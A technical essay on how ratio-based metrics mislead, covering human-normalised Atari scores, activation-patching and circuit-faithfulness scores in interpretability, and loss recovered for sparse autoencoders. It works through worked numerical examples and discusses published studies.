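However, the median does not reflect progress on the hardest games. Gruslys and colleagues point out that an agent that scores 0 in Montezuma's Revenge gets the same median as one that scores 2,500, because both are below the human score of about 4,750. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, adds that developers can raise the median by tuning an agent for games near the middle.

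**Capping** sets every score above 100% to 100% and, usually, every score below zero to zero. The capped mean measures how close an agent is to human level on every task. It discards all differences above human level. In Double Dunk, for example, a loss by 16 points and a perfect win both count as 100%. Fan reports that, of two DeepMind agents, Agent57 leads on the capped score but trails MuZero on both the mean and the median, because Agent57 is strong on the games where most agents fail and MuZero has larger margins on the other games. A higher cap keeps more differences. One variant that Fan reviews uses human world records as the reference and caps scores at 200%. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also caps its ratios.

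**A log transform** compresses large scores without making them equal. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) found that normalised scores still differed between games by many orders of magnitude, and replaced each percentage *x* with log₁₀(1 + max(0, *x*)). A rise from 0% to 1%, from 100% to 200% or from 1,000% to 2,000% then adds about 0.30, so a barely detectable improvement on a hard game counts as much as doubling a superhuman score. The transform sets all scores below random play to 0, because a logarithm needs a positive number.

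**Ranks** can be used instead of scores. Gruslys and colleagues ranked all the algorithms on each game and averaged the ranks. They also computed Elo ratings, a chess system that rates players by who beats whom. Both methods give each game the same weight, but they count a win by one point as much as a win by 100,000. Using ranks or Elo ratings instead of scores can change which algorithm comes out ahead. When games started from positions that human players had reached, their agent, Reactor, had a median human-normalised score of 1.65, against 1.53 for a rival agent, Rainbow. But Rainbow had the better mean rank (4.18 against 4.58) and the higher Elo rating (186 against 156). Gruslys and colleagues state that Reactor beat every other algorithm on all the metrics, but this is true only of a version trained on 2.5 times as much data.

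A mean rank also depends on which other agents are in the comparison. Suppose agent A beats agent B on two games and loses to it on a third, so that A's mean rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. If we add two agents that finish below both of them on the first two games but between them on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.0, while B's stay at 2, 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.67. B now leads, although neither agent's scores have changed.

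**The interquartile mean**, proposed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021), is a compromise between the mean and the median. It pools the scores from all games and training runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It uses half of the scores where the median uses one or two, so it is less erratic, and Video Pinball cannot dominate it. But it still drops the hardest games. With 55 scores, it removes 13 from each end, and for both PSER and PER the bottom 13 include Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Pitfall. The two interquartile means also cover partly different sets of games. For example, PSER's excludes its score of 13% in Venture, while PER's includes its score of 94%.

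A plot can keep some of the information that averaging loses. Bellemare and colleagues proposed showing, for every score threshold, the share of games on which an agent exceeds it. If one agent's curve is above another's everywhere, most ways of averaging will give that agent the higher score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on whether the reader cares more about games where agents score low or games where they score high.

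### What recent papers report

The human-normalised score is still in use. Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025), in *Hadamax Encoding*, changed the part of a game-playing agent that processes images. They report a headline performance gain of 80% over the unmodified agent, with the median human-normalised score over 57 games as the main measure. They also plot the share of games above each threshold and publish the raw scores. In Double Dunk, the new agent averaged −1.8, a narrow loss, which is 764% of human performance on the references above. The median limits the effect of that score because it depends only on whether the score is above or below the middle.

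For a smaller test on ten games, Kooi and colleagues used a formula from Aitchison and colleagues that estimates the 57-game median from a weighted sum of log-transformed scores. Double Dunk, one of the ten games, has a weight of 0.0852. Improving from the human score to a perfect score in Double Dunk would raise the estimated median by 29%, although the true median might not change at all.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, studied agents that learn a simulator of a game and train inside it. They froze each finished simulator, trained a new agent in it from scratch, and tested that agent in the real game. For each of 26 games, they divided the change in score from the original agent to the new one by the human score minus the random score. The random score cancels out of the numerator but remains in the denominator, so a small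 gap between the human and random scores still inflates the result. They used the normalised change to colour a chart, and reported beside it that the new agents did worse than the originals on 23, 22, 22 and 26 of the 26 games for the four systems tested this way. These counts do not depend on the denominator, so neither does the conclusion that the simulators are weak.

### Denominators that can be zero or negative

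Some papers put an absolute value in the denominator. Brittain and colleagues, following earlier work on PER, define the normalised score as

(agent − random) / |human − random|

The absolute value in the denominator matters only when the human scores below random play, which never happens in the 55 games. Suppose random play scores 10, the human 5 and an agent 20. Without the absolute value, the agent's normalised score is 10/(−5), or −200%, although it beat both. With it, the agent gets +200%, and better agents get higher scores. But the human now gets −100% instead of 100%, so the score is no longer a share of human performance. The absolute value also doesn't help when the denominator is close to zero.

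The same paper plots a percentage change over the rival agent for all 60 games it tested, five of which have no human reference:

(PSER − PER) / PER

The formula divides by the rival's raw score, which can be negative or zero. In Pitfall, PSER scored 0.0, better than PER's −8.8, but the formula gives 8.8/(−8.8), or −100%. In Skiing, PSER scored −9,807.1, worse than PER's −8,343.3, but the formula gives +17.5%. In Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge, both agents scored zero, so the percentage change is 0/0, which is undefined.

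Percentage changes are lopsided even when all scores are positive. In Zaxxon, PER scored 790.0 and PSER 6,207.5, a rise of 686%. Swapping the agents turns this into a fall of 87%. A non-negative score can't fall by more than 100%, but it can rise without limit, so an average of percentage changes favours whichever agent is in the numerator.

### How the reference can choose the winner

Fleming and Wallace described the general problem for computer benchmarks in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986). Suppose system A scores 10 and 20 on two tasks, and system B scores 20 and 10.

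| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B divided by A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| A divided by B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

Suppose system A scores 10 and 20 on two tasks, and system B scores 20 and 10. If we divide each score by a reference system's score on the same task and average the ratios, B is 25% better when A is the reference, and A is 25% better when B is. With a third system as the reference, the winner depends on that system's scores. If it scores 5 and 20, A's ratios are 2 and 1 and B's are 4 and 0.5, so B leads with an average of 2.25 to A's 1.5. If it scores 20 and 5, A leads by the same margin. In each case, the task with the smaller reference score gets more weight, so the system that is better on that task wins.

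The geometric mean multiplies the *n* ratios and takes the *n*th root. It avoids the problem because the geometric mean of a set of quotients is the quotient of the geometric means. If *G* stands for the geometric mean and *r* for the references, then

*G*(A/*r*) / *G*(B/*r*) = [*G*(A)/*G*(*r*)] / [*G*(B)/*G*(*r*)] = *G*(A)/*G*(B)

The references cancel, so they cannot affect the comparison between A and B. In the example, *G*(A) and *G*(B) are both √200, so the systems tie whichever reference is used.

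The median does not have this property. Fan reports that MuZero has a much higher median than an agent called GDI-H³ when the reference is an average human, but a lower one when the reference is the human world record. Fan helped develop GDI-H³ and argues for the world-record reference. This involvement is no reason to reject the argument, but the example shows how much can depend on the choice of reference.

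The geometric mean only partly protects comparisons of floor-ceiling ratios. The denominator, human minus random, cancels as before, but the random score is also subtracted in the numerator, where it does not cancel. In the example above, a floor of 5 on the first task and 0 on the second gives A numerators of 5 and 20 and B numerators of 15 and 10, so B's geometric mean is 22% higher. If the floors are swapped, A's is 22% higher.

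The geometric mean also gives the same weight to equal proportional gains. Doubling a score of 0.3% counts as much as doubling one of 300%, which is reasonable only if the evaluator cares about both equally. Small changes in scores close to zero can therefore have a large effect. In a 57-game average, a fall from 1% to 0.01% on one game lowers the geometric mean by 8%, enough to cancel a doubling on six other games. Both scores are practically indistinguishable from random play, so the change may be noise.

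A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and a negative score usually leaves it without a useful meaning. PSER's geometric mean over the 55 games would be zero because of Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge. PER has the same two zeros and also scored slightly below random play in Chopper Command. Adding a small constant to every score, as the log transform does, gives a usable number, but the result depends on the constant chosen. A rise from 0% to 1% counts as one doubling if the constant is 1 percentage point, but as almost seven if it is 0.01 points. The references also no longer cancel exactly, because the constant is added after the division.

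## False peaks and hidden peaks in interpretability plots

Interpretability researchers often plot a ratio across a model's layers, token positions or training checkpoints. A small denominator can produce the highest point in such a plot, either because it dips there or because it is tiny everywhere and magnifies a small variation in the numerator. Readers tend to take that point as the place where the model performs the computation being studied.

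### When the denominator dips

The figures below are hypothetical. At each of five layers, *N* is the fall in the logit difference from ablating one component, and *D* is the fall from ablating the whole layer.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| *D* | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| *N*/*D* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

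The ratio is flat except at layer 3, where it is eight times as high. But the component's effect is smallest there, about a fifth of its size in layer 1. The ratio rises because *D* falls much further, to a fortieth of its value in layer 1.

The value of 0.80 is correct as a share, since the component accounts for most of layer 3's small effect. It is a false peak only if a reader takes it to show where the component matters most. It is also the least certain point on the plot. If every *D* has a standard error of 0.02, moving *D* by one standard error changes the ratio in layer 1 by about 1%, but changes the ratio in layer 3 to 0.57 or 1.33, depending on the direction.

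A real peak can disappear in the same way. If *N* in layer 3 were 0.90, more than four times its value in any other layer, and *D* were 9.0, the ratio would be 0.10 in all five layers. The plot would be flat, even though the component and the layer as a whole would both have their largest effect in layer 3.

Ratios plotted over training tend to start high and then fall, because the denominator is small while the model can hardly do the task. Suppose part of a model produces a logit difference of 0.10 at an early checkpoint, where the full model produces 0.02, and 2.4 at the end of training, where the full model produces 3.0. The ratio falls from 500% to 80%, although the part's effect has grown 24-fold. Plotting *N* and *D* alongside the ratio makes all of these cases easy to recognise.

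### When the denominator is tiny everywhere

Activation patching usually avoids dips, because its reference stays the same from layer to layer. The standard score is the normalised logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define as

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD is the logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer. Like other floor-ceiling ratios, the score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If LD is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises it to 4 scores 1.25 and a patch that lowers it to −2 scores −0.25. A score can be negative because some components reduce the logit of the right answer, so restoring their clean activity makes the output worse.

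For a single prompt pair, dividing by a constant can make a trivial peak look important, though it cannot move the peak. Suppose LD is 0.55 on the clean prompt and 0.50 on the corrupted one, and patching each of five layers gives 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.49 and 0.51. The scores are 0, 0.4, 1.2, −0.2 and 0.2, so layer 3 appears to restore more than the whole behaviour, even though the raw change there is only 0.06. On a prompt pair with a gap of 4 between clean and corrupted LD, the same change would score 0.015.

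Averaging over prompts can also change the shape of the plot. Suppose a researcher patches 100 prompt pairs. On 99 of them the gap is 4, and patching any layer raises LD by 0.4, for a score of 0.1. On the last pair the gap is 0.02, and patching raises LD by 0.4 in layer 3 but has no effect in other layers. That pair's score of 20 in layer 3 lifts the layer's average to 0.30, compared with 0.10 in the other layers. Dividing the summed changes in LD by the summed gaps instead gives 0.10 in every layer.

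Code for this score often contains a guard against division by zero. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) includes code that replaces the denominator with 1 when the clean and corrupted logit differences are exactly equal. This prevents a crash but leaves small denominators unchanged. A raw change of 0.05 scores 0.05 when the two logit differences are equal, but 50 when they differ by 0.001.

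The same code takes the absolute value of the denominator, as some Atari scores do. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso added this for prompts the model gets wrong, where a search for high scores would otherwise favour components that make the answer worse. The drawback is the same as in Atari. The clean run scores −1 on these prompts, so a score of 1 no longer means the patch has restored the clean result. Few prompts can have been affected, since the model was right about 96% of the time.

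Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used the score to study Mamba, a recurrent language model, on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Their plots over layers and token positions, averaged over 80 prompts, show the largest effects in layers 0 and 39 of 48. They then checked these layers with two methods that don't use the same denominator. When they removed each layer's output and measured the probability of the right name, the results again pointed to layers 0 and 39. They also searched for the smallest set of layers that had to pass task information between tokens. This set always included layer 39, but included layer 0 only 18% of the time. The evidence for layer 39 therefore doesn't depend on the normalisation.

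### Peaks that come from the numerator

The choice of measure can sharpen or hide a peak before any division. Zhang and Nanda showed this in 2023 with GPT-2 XL. Kevin Meng and colleagues had earlier concluded that the model recalls facts mainly in its middle layers, at the last token of the subject (such as the end of "Eiffel Tower"). Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, five adjacent layers at a time. For each measure, they divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

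| How the researchers corrupted the subject | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to it | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has by far the largest effect in both rows when the metric is probability, but when the metric is logit difference, it has a small lead in one row and less effect than the middle tokens in the other.

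*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why probability gives overly sharp plots. A model's components add their outputs together, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting point. Suppose there are only two possible answers and three patches each add 2 to the logit difference. Moving it from −5 to −3 raises the probability of the right answer by 4 percentage points, moving it from −1 to 1 raises it by 46, and moving it from 3 to 5 raises it by 4. A plot of probability would show a tall peak for the second patch, although all three add the same amount to the logit difference.

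Probability can also hide a component that harms performance. GPT-2 small has two attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that noticeably hurt its performance on IOI. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In one experiment, the corrupted prompts left the right name with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The threshold for a harmful head was −0.027, almost at this limit. One of the two heads scored only −0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads when they used logit difference, which has no such limit.

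Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference can rise merely because the wrong answer has become less likely. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately may make both answers equally likely, which brings the logit difference to 0. With a clean value of 3 and a corrupted value of −1, this patch scores (0 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.25, although it has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers.

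The corruption method and the number of layers patched together also affect the peaks. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but not when they replaced it with another subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Patching 3, 5 or 10 adjacent layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively, as patching the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. The joint effect may be real, but it comes from patching the whole window and is weak evidence that any single layer matters.

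### Circuit faithfulness and the choice of ablation

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Faithfulness is the remaining behaviour as a share of the full model's behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tests how much this score depends on measurement details.

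Their main case was a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found for IOI in GPT-2 small. Faithfulness here is a plain ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100%

Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. They ablated whole components, and at each token position they replaced a component's activity with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure:

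- Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores.
- Using activity from another prompt instead of an average gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components.
- Ablating every token position, including those that the circuit uses, gave lower scores.
- Averaging over a larger set of sentences gave higher scores.

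Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. The version of the test that best matches this description gave a median well above 100%, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, possibly because it omits components that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a researcher who finds only half of the helpful components, and none of the harmful ones, may seem to have recovered the full behaviour.

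All of this variation comes from the numerator, because ablating the rest of the model does not change the full model's logit difference. Faithfulness can therefore vary for the same circuit even when the denominator is good.

The ablation also partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny model that was compiled from code rather than trained, so they knew its algorithm exactly. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activity with activity from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information and makes the connection seem essential. In an earlier comparison, three automatic methods for finding circuits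 had failed to fully recover this model's correct circuit. The researchers had defined that circuit using zeros, while the methods used or approximated activity from other inputs. All three methods recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it using activity from other inputs and had every method score connections instead of whole components.

Results on a trained model can differ just as much. Pythia-2.8B, an open model from EleutherAI, can name the sport a famous athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model by replacing its activity with average activity, it chose the right sport out of three about 33% of the time, as random guessing would. When they used activity from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement activity pointed to a wrong answer.

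### Scores of tens of thousands of percent

Miller and colleagues also found that faithfulness varied widely between prompts, even with a fixed method. On a few prompts, it reached tens of thousands of percent. If the full model's logit difference were 3, a score of 20,000% would require the circuit to produce a logit difference of 600, which is implausible. The denominators on these prompts must therefore have been very small.

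The scores of ordinary prompts varied too. The interquartile range, which a few extreme values cannot affect, reached 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that very high and very low scores may cancel out.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks:

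- **Subject-verb agreement:** choosing a singular or plural verb to match the subject.
- **IOI:** choosing the right name.
- **Greater-than:** completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with two digits above 45.

They define the behaviour of the full model *G* on a prompt pair as

*Q*_G = *M*_G(clean) − *M*_G(corrupted)

For IOI, *M* is the logit difference. For the other two tasks, it is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. To measure a circuit *G*′, they run the clean prompt but hold every connection outside the circuit at its value from the corrupted prompt. *Q*_G′ is the resulting change in *M* from the corrupted run. The two scores are

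faithfulness = *Q*_G′ / *Q*_G

unfaithfulness *U* = |1 − *Q*_G′ / *Q*_G|

This faithfulness is a floor-ceiling ratio, unlike the score that Miller and colleagues examined, and has the same form as the normalised logit difference. A perfect circuit has an unfaithfulness of 0. An empty circuit reproduces the corrupted run, so *Q*_G′ is 0 and its unfaithfulness is 1.

On one subject-verb prompt, sample 78, a circuit of 31 connections in GPT-2 small had an unfaithfulness score of 0.267. As Wu and colleagues added connections, the score rose to around 80, which would make the larger circuit about 80 times worse than no circuit at all. They had searched for a circuit for this prompt alone, so the high score did not come from fitting one circuit to many different prompts.

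The definition limits how large the denominator can have been. Unfaithfulness can be rewritten as

*U* = |*Q*_G′ − *Q*_G| / |*Q*_G|

The numerator is the gap between the circuit's value of *M* and the full model's on the clean prompt. On this task, *M* is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1 and the gap cannot exceed 2. A score of 80 means that the denominator, |*Q*_G|, was at most 2/80, or 0.025. Changing the subject from singular to plural barely changed the full model's output, so there was almost no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce.

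The low score of 0.267 is no more informative. Wu and colleagues point out that a single prompt compares the circuit with the model at only one input, where a poor circuit can match the model by coincidence. Adding connections may bring the circuit closer to the model overall but further from it at that input. The plot of unfaithfulness against circuit size therefore has a false peak of the second type, in which a tiny constant denominator magnifies changes in the numerator.

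Pessimistic unfaithfulness is meant to reduce these fluctuations. It is the worst score among all tested circuits of at least a given size, so it can only fall or stay level as the circuit grows. For sample 78, the pessimistic score at 31 connections is therefore around 80 instead of 0.267.

### Why small behaviours get poor scores

Wu and colleagues compared each prompt's pessimistic score with the size of its behaviour, |*Q*_G|. Prompts with a small |*Q*_G| tended to have worse unfaithfulness, but their raw errors before the division, |*Q*_G′ − *Q*_G|, tended to be smaller.

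Both correlations can hold because the raw error grows more slowly than the behaviour. Suppose three prompts have behaviours of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50 and raw errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The errors rise while the unfaithfulness scores fall from 2 to 0.3 to 0.1, so the two measures rank the prompts in opposite orders.

This leaves the question of why the error does not shrink in proportion to the behaviour. Wu and colleagues trace it to the way a model's connections respond to different prompts. They give each connection a score for its contribution to the behaviour and sort the scores by absolute size. Their argument has four steps:

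1. On prompts with a small |*Q*_G|, the total score is spread more evenly, with a larger share belonging to connections far down the list.
2. A circuit with a fixed number of connections consists roughly of those at the top of the list, so on these prompts it includes a smaller share of the total.
3. The connections outside the circuit therefore matter more relative to those inside it.
4. The circuit reproduces a smaller share of the behaviour, and its unfaithfulness is worse.

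The pattern behind the first step is called selective contribution scaling. When a prompt produces a stronger behaviour, the important connections contribute much more, while the others' contributions hardly change.

A constructed example shows how this can produce extreme scores. Suppose contributions add up and the connections outside the circuit contribute −0.015 on every prompt. On one prompt the circuit contributes 0.50, so *Q*_G is 0.485 and unfaithfulness is 0.015/0.485, or 0.03. On another the circuit contributes 0.02, so *Q*_G is 0.005 and unfaithfulness is 0.015/0.005, or 3. The raw error is 0.015 in both cases. In this additive picture, a score above 1 requires the connections inside and outside the circuit to pull in opposite directions. An even spread of scores is not enough to produce one, because it reflects only their absolute sizes.

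The evidence for each step of the explanation is a correlation, which Wu and colleagues checked for every prompt template, on both models and at every circuit size they tested. The trends mostly held, but many correlations were not statistically significant, which they attribute to templates where nearly all prompts already had good scores. On the greater-than task, the raw error first rose with |*Q*_G| and then fell. They removed all points above 70% of each template's range of |*Q*_G|, so the positive correlation describes only part of the data. The explanation is plausible, but these correlations do not prove that selective contribution scaling causes the poor scores.

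Some circuit failures are real, and the raw values can reveal them. In another test, Wu and colleagues applied the circuit they had found for one subject-verb prompt to a second prompt with a different sentence structure. On the second prompt, the full model favoured plural verbs by 0.120 in probability, and the prompt's own circuit favoured them by 0.072. The first prompt's circuit favoured singular verbs by 0.224. This reversal does not depend on a small denominator. It fits their finding that models use different circuits for different wordings of the same task, which they consider a more serious problem than the variation in faithfulness scores.

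### What faithfulness is still good for

Wu and colleagues still recommend faithfulness for tracking how a circuit improves as it grows. On a single prompt the denominator stays the same, and the pessimistic score removes accidental matches. They advise against using faithfulness to compare prompts, because a worse score on one prompt does not mean its circuit is missing more of the important connections.

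Scores over many prompts are more reliable, but researchers can calculate them either as a mean of ratios, by averaging each prompt's unfaithfulness, or as a ratio of totals:

|Σ(*Q*_G − *Q*_G′) / Σ*Q*_G|

For the two prompts in the additive example, the mean of the separate scores is about 1.5, while the formula above gives 0.03/0.49, or 0.06. The circuit looks worse than an empty one by the first measure and nearly perfect by the second. The difference also appears in practice. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences before dividing them, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the separate percentages instead gave substantially higher faithfulness on the same circuit.

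Wu and colleagues prefer to sum first, for two reasons. Most methods for finding circuits already add up each connection's scores over all prompts, so they search for a circuit that explains the summed behaviour. Summing first also gives little weight to prompts where the model barely shows the behaviour.

However, summing allows errors in opposite directions to cancel. Suppose two prompts both have a *Q*_G of 1, and the circuit gives 1.5 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The summed formula gives an unfaithfulness of 0, although the circuit is wrong by half on both prompts. Miller and colleagues were concerned about this cancellation, and their concern still applies despite the argument about small denominators. Summing the absolute errors before dividing gives (0.5 + 0.5)/2, or 0.5, and still keeps small denominators from dominating.

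The choice also matters when researchers use faithfulness to set a circuit's size. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four language models detect errors in simple arithmetic. For each of eight prompt templates, they ranked connections using 5,000 prompt pairs, then used another 1,000 pairs to find the smallest set of top-ranked connections with faithfulness between 99% and 101%. The resulting circuits contained 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total.

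A score near 100% can reflect either accuracy on most prompts or errors that cancel, so meeting the target does not show that a circuit works on individual prompts. The study kept only prompt pairs on which the model accepted the correct solution and rejected the faulty one. This helps with small denominators because it excludes pairs where the model's answer does not change, which are likely to have the smallest gaps between the clean and corrupted runs.

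### Correlation from a shared denominator

Dividing two unrelated quantities by the same varying denominator makes them correlate. Karl Pearson described this effect in 1897 and called it spurious correlation. Suppose *A* and *B* are the effects of two components on a set of prompts, and a researcher divides both by the full model's behaviour *D*. For small relative changes *a*, *b* and *d* in the three quantities,

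relative change in *A*/*D* ≈ *a* − *d*

relative change in *B*/*D* ≈ *b* − *d*

Both expressions contain −*d*, so a prompt with an unusually small *D* raises both ratios. If *A*, *B* and *D* vary independently, and *v* stands for the standard deviation of each divided by its mean, the correlation between the ratios is approximately

*v*_D² / √((*v*_A² + *v*_D²)(*v*_B² + *v*_D²))

When both numerators and the denominator *D* vary equally in relative terms, the correlation between the ratios is 0.5. If *D* varies twice as much as the numerators, the correlation is 0.8, and if it varies half as much, the correlation is 0.2. A constant denominator produces no correlation.

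A dip in the denominator can have a much stronger effect. Suppose a second component in the five-layer example has effects of 0.05, 0.07, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.05. Its raw effects are weakly negatively correlated with the first component's, at about −0.3. Dividing by *D* gives ratios of 0.03, 0.04, 1.20, 0.02 and 0.02, which also peak at layer 3. The two sets of ratios have a correlation above 0.99, so a reader could easily conclude that the components work together in that layer.

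Researchers can estimate how much correlation the division creates by shuffling the raw values of *A* between prompts, dividing them by the unshuffled *D*, and recomputing the correlation with *B*/*D*. Repeating this many times gives the range of correlations to expect when *A* is unrelated to both *B* and *D*. An observed correlation within that range is no evidence of a link between the components.

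The same problem arises when a researcher correlates a ratio with its own denominator. If *A* and *D* are independent and vary equally in relative terms, the correlation between *A*/*D* and *D* is about −0.7. Wu and colleagues found a negative correlation between unfaithfulness and |*Q*_G|, but this is weak evidence by itself because |*Q*_G| is the denominator of unfaithfulness. Their result for the raw error is more useful, though it is also partly built in. An empty circuit has a raw error of exactly |*Q*_G|, so if a circuit reproduces little of the behaviour, its raw error will automatically correlate positively with |*Q*_G|. The result still supports their narrower claim that prompts with extreme scores do not usually have large raw errors.

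## References that make every method look good

An extreme reference causes the opposite problem from a small denominator. If the reference case is bad enough, almost any method beats it, every score is near 100%, and large differences between methods shrink to a point or two. Scores are also too high when the scale has no true zero, because a method that has kept nothing still scores above zero.

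### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known case comes from sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to break a model's activations into parts they can understand. A single number in a layer's vector (list) of activations often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *x*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *x*₀ is a constant, each *d*ᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) measures how strongly that feature is present. The dictionary contains far more features than the vector has numbers, but only a few are active on any one input. In an example from *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit activated features for plural nouns, plants and fruits, and also one for the company Apple.

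The usual training objective adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty on the sum of the *f*ᵢ. These goals conflict, because a reconstruction with fewer active features is easier to interpret but less accurate. Researchers therefore report the average number of active features, known as L0, and a second measure, usually loss recovered, which shows how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

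### Loss recovered

To calculate loss recovered, a researcher runs the language model on the same text three times: unchanged, with one layer's activations replaced by their reconstruction, and with those activations set to zero. If the three cross-entropy losses are *L*_orig, *L*_rec and *L*_zero, then

loss recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_rec) / (*L*_zero − *L*_orig)

This is a floor-ceiling ratio with zero ablation as the floor. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) explains that an autoencoder scores 0% if it always outputs zeros and 100% if it is perfect.

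Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and zero ablation raises it to 12.0. The table shows scores for three reconstructions, with either zero ablation or a milder ablation with a loss of 5.0 as the reference.

| Loss with the reconstruction | Rise in loss | Loss recovered, reference 12.0 | Loss recovered, reference 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 0.16 | 98.2% | 92% |
| 3.32 | 0.32 | 96.4% | 84% |
| 4.00 | 1.00 | 88.9% | 50% |

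The second reconstruction raises the loss twice as much as the first, yet it scores less than 2 points lower with zero ablation as the reference. The third scores almost 89%, although it is poor by any practical standard. It raises the loss by 1.00, which reduces the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 63%.

A loss of 12.0 is worse than the loss of a model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability, which is ln 50,000, or 10.8. If a reconstruction destroyed everything except the model's knowledge of how common each token is, the loss might be around 7 and the score would be 56%, so more than half of the scale would cover reconstructions that preserve nothing about the text.

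Zero ablation does the most harm in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and all later layers read from, because it erases everything the earlier layers have computed. Zeroing a single layer's output usually does much less harm, since the residual stream still carries the other layers' contributions. Scores from different places in a model are therefore hard to compare. Suppose zeroing one layer's output raises the loss only from 3.0 to 3.5, and an autoencoder for that output raises it to 3.05. That autoencoder scores 90%, while the first autoencoder in the table scores 98.2% even though it raises the loss by more than three times as much.

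Reconstruction error can also look small when it is compared with a poor reference. Suppose an activation has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and its reconstruction has a mean squared error of 0.5. Always guessing zero gives an error of 101, and always guessing the mean gives an error of 1. The reconstruction therefore removes 99.5% of the error compared with guessing zero, but only 50% compared with guessing the mean. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean as its reference for this measure.

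### Measuring the damage in training compute

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI objected to loss recovered because even a very poor explanation of a model's behaviour can score highly when the reference is a zeroed residual stream. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features and reconstructed activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. It scored 98.2%, which they reported only in a footnote, but using its reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

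They proposed this compute comparison as a more natural measure. It relies on loss falling regularly as training compute increases. A researcher takes a curve of loss against compute for models of the same design, finds the compute at which the curve reaches the damaged model's loss, and divides that by the full model's compute.

An invented curve shows how the measure behaves. Let *C* be compute as a share of the full model's, and let

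loss = 1.7 + 1.3 × *C*^(−0.05)

The full model has *C* = 1 and a loss of 3.0, as before.

| Loss with the reconstruction | Loss recovered, reference 12.0 | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.08 | 99.1% | 30% |
| 3.16 | 98.2% | 10% |
| 3.32 | 96.4% | 1.2% |

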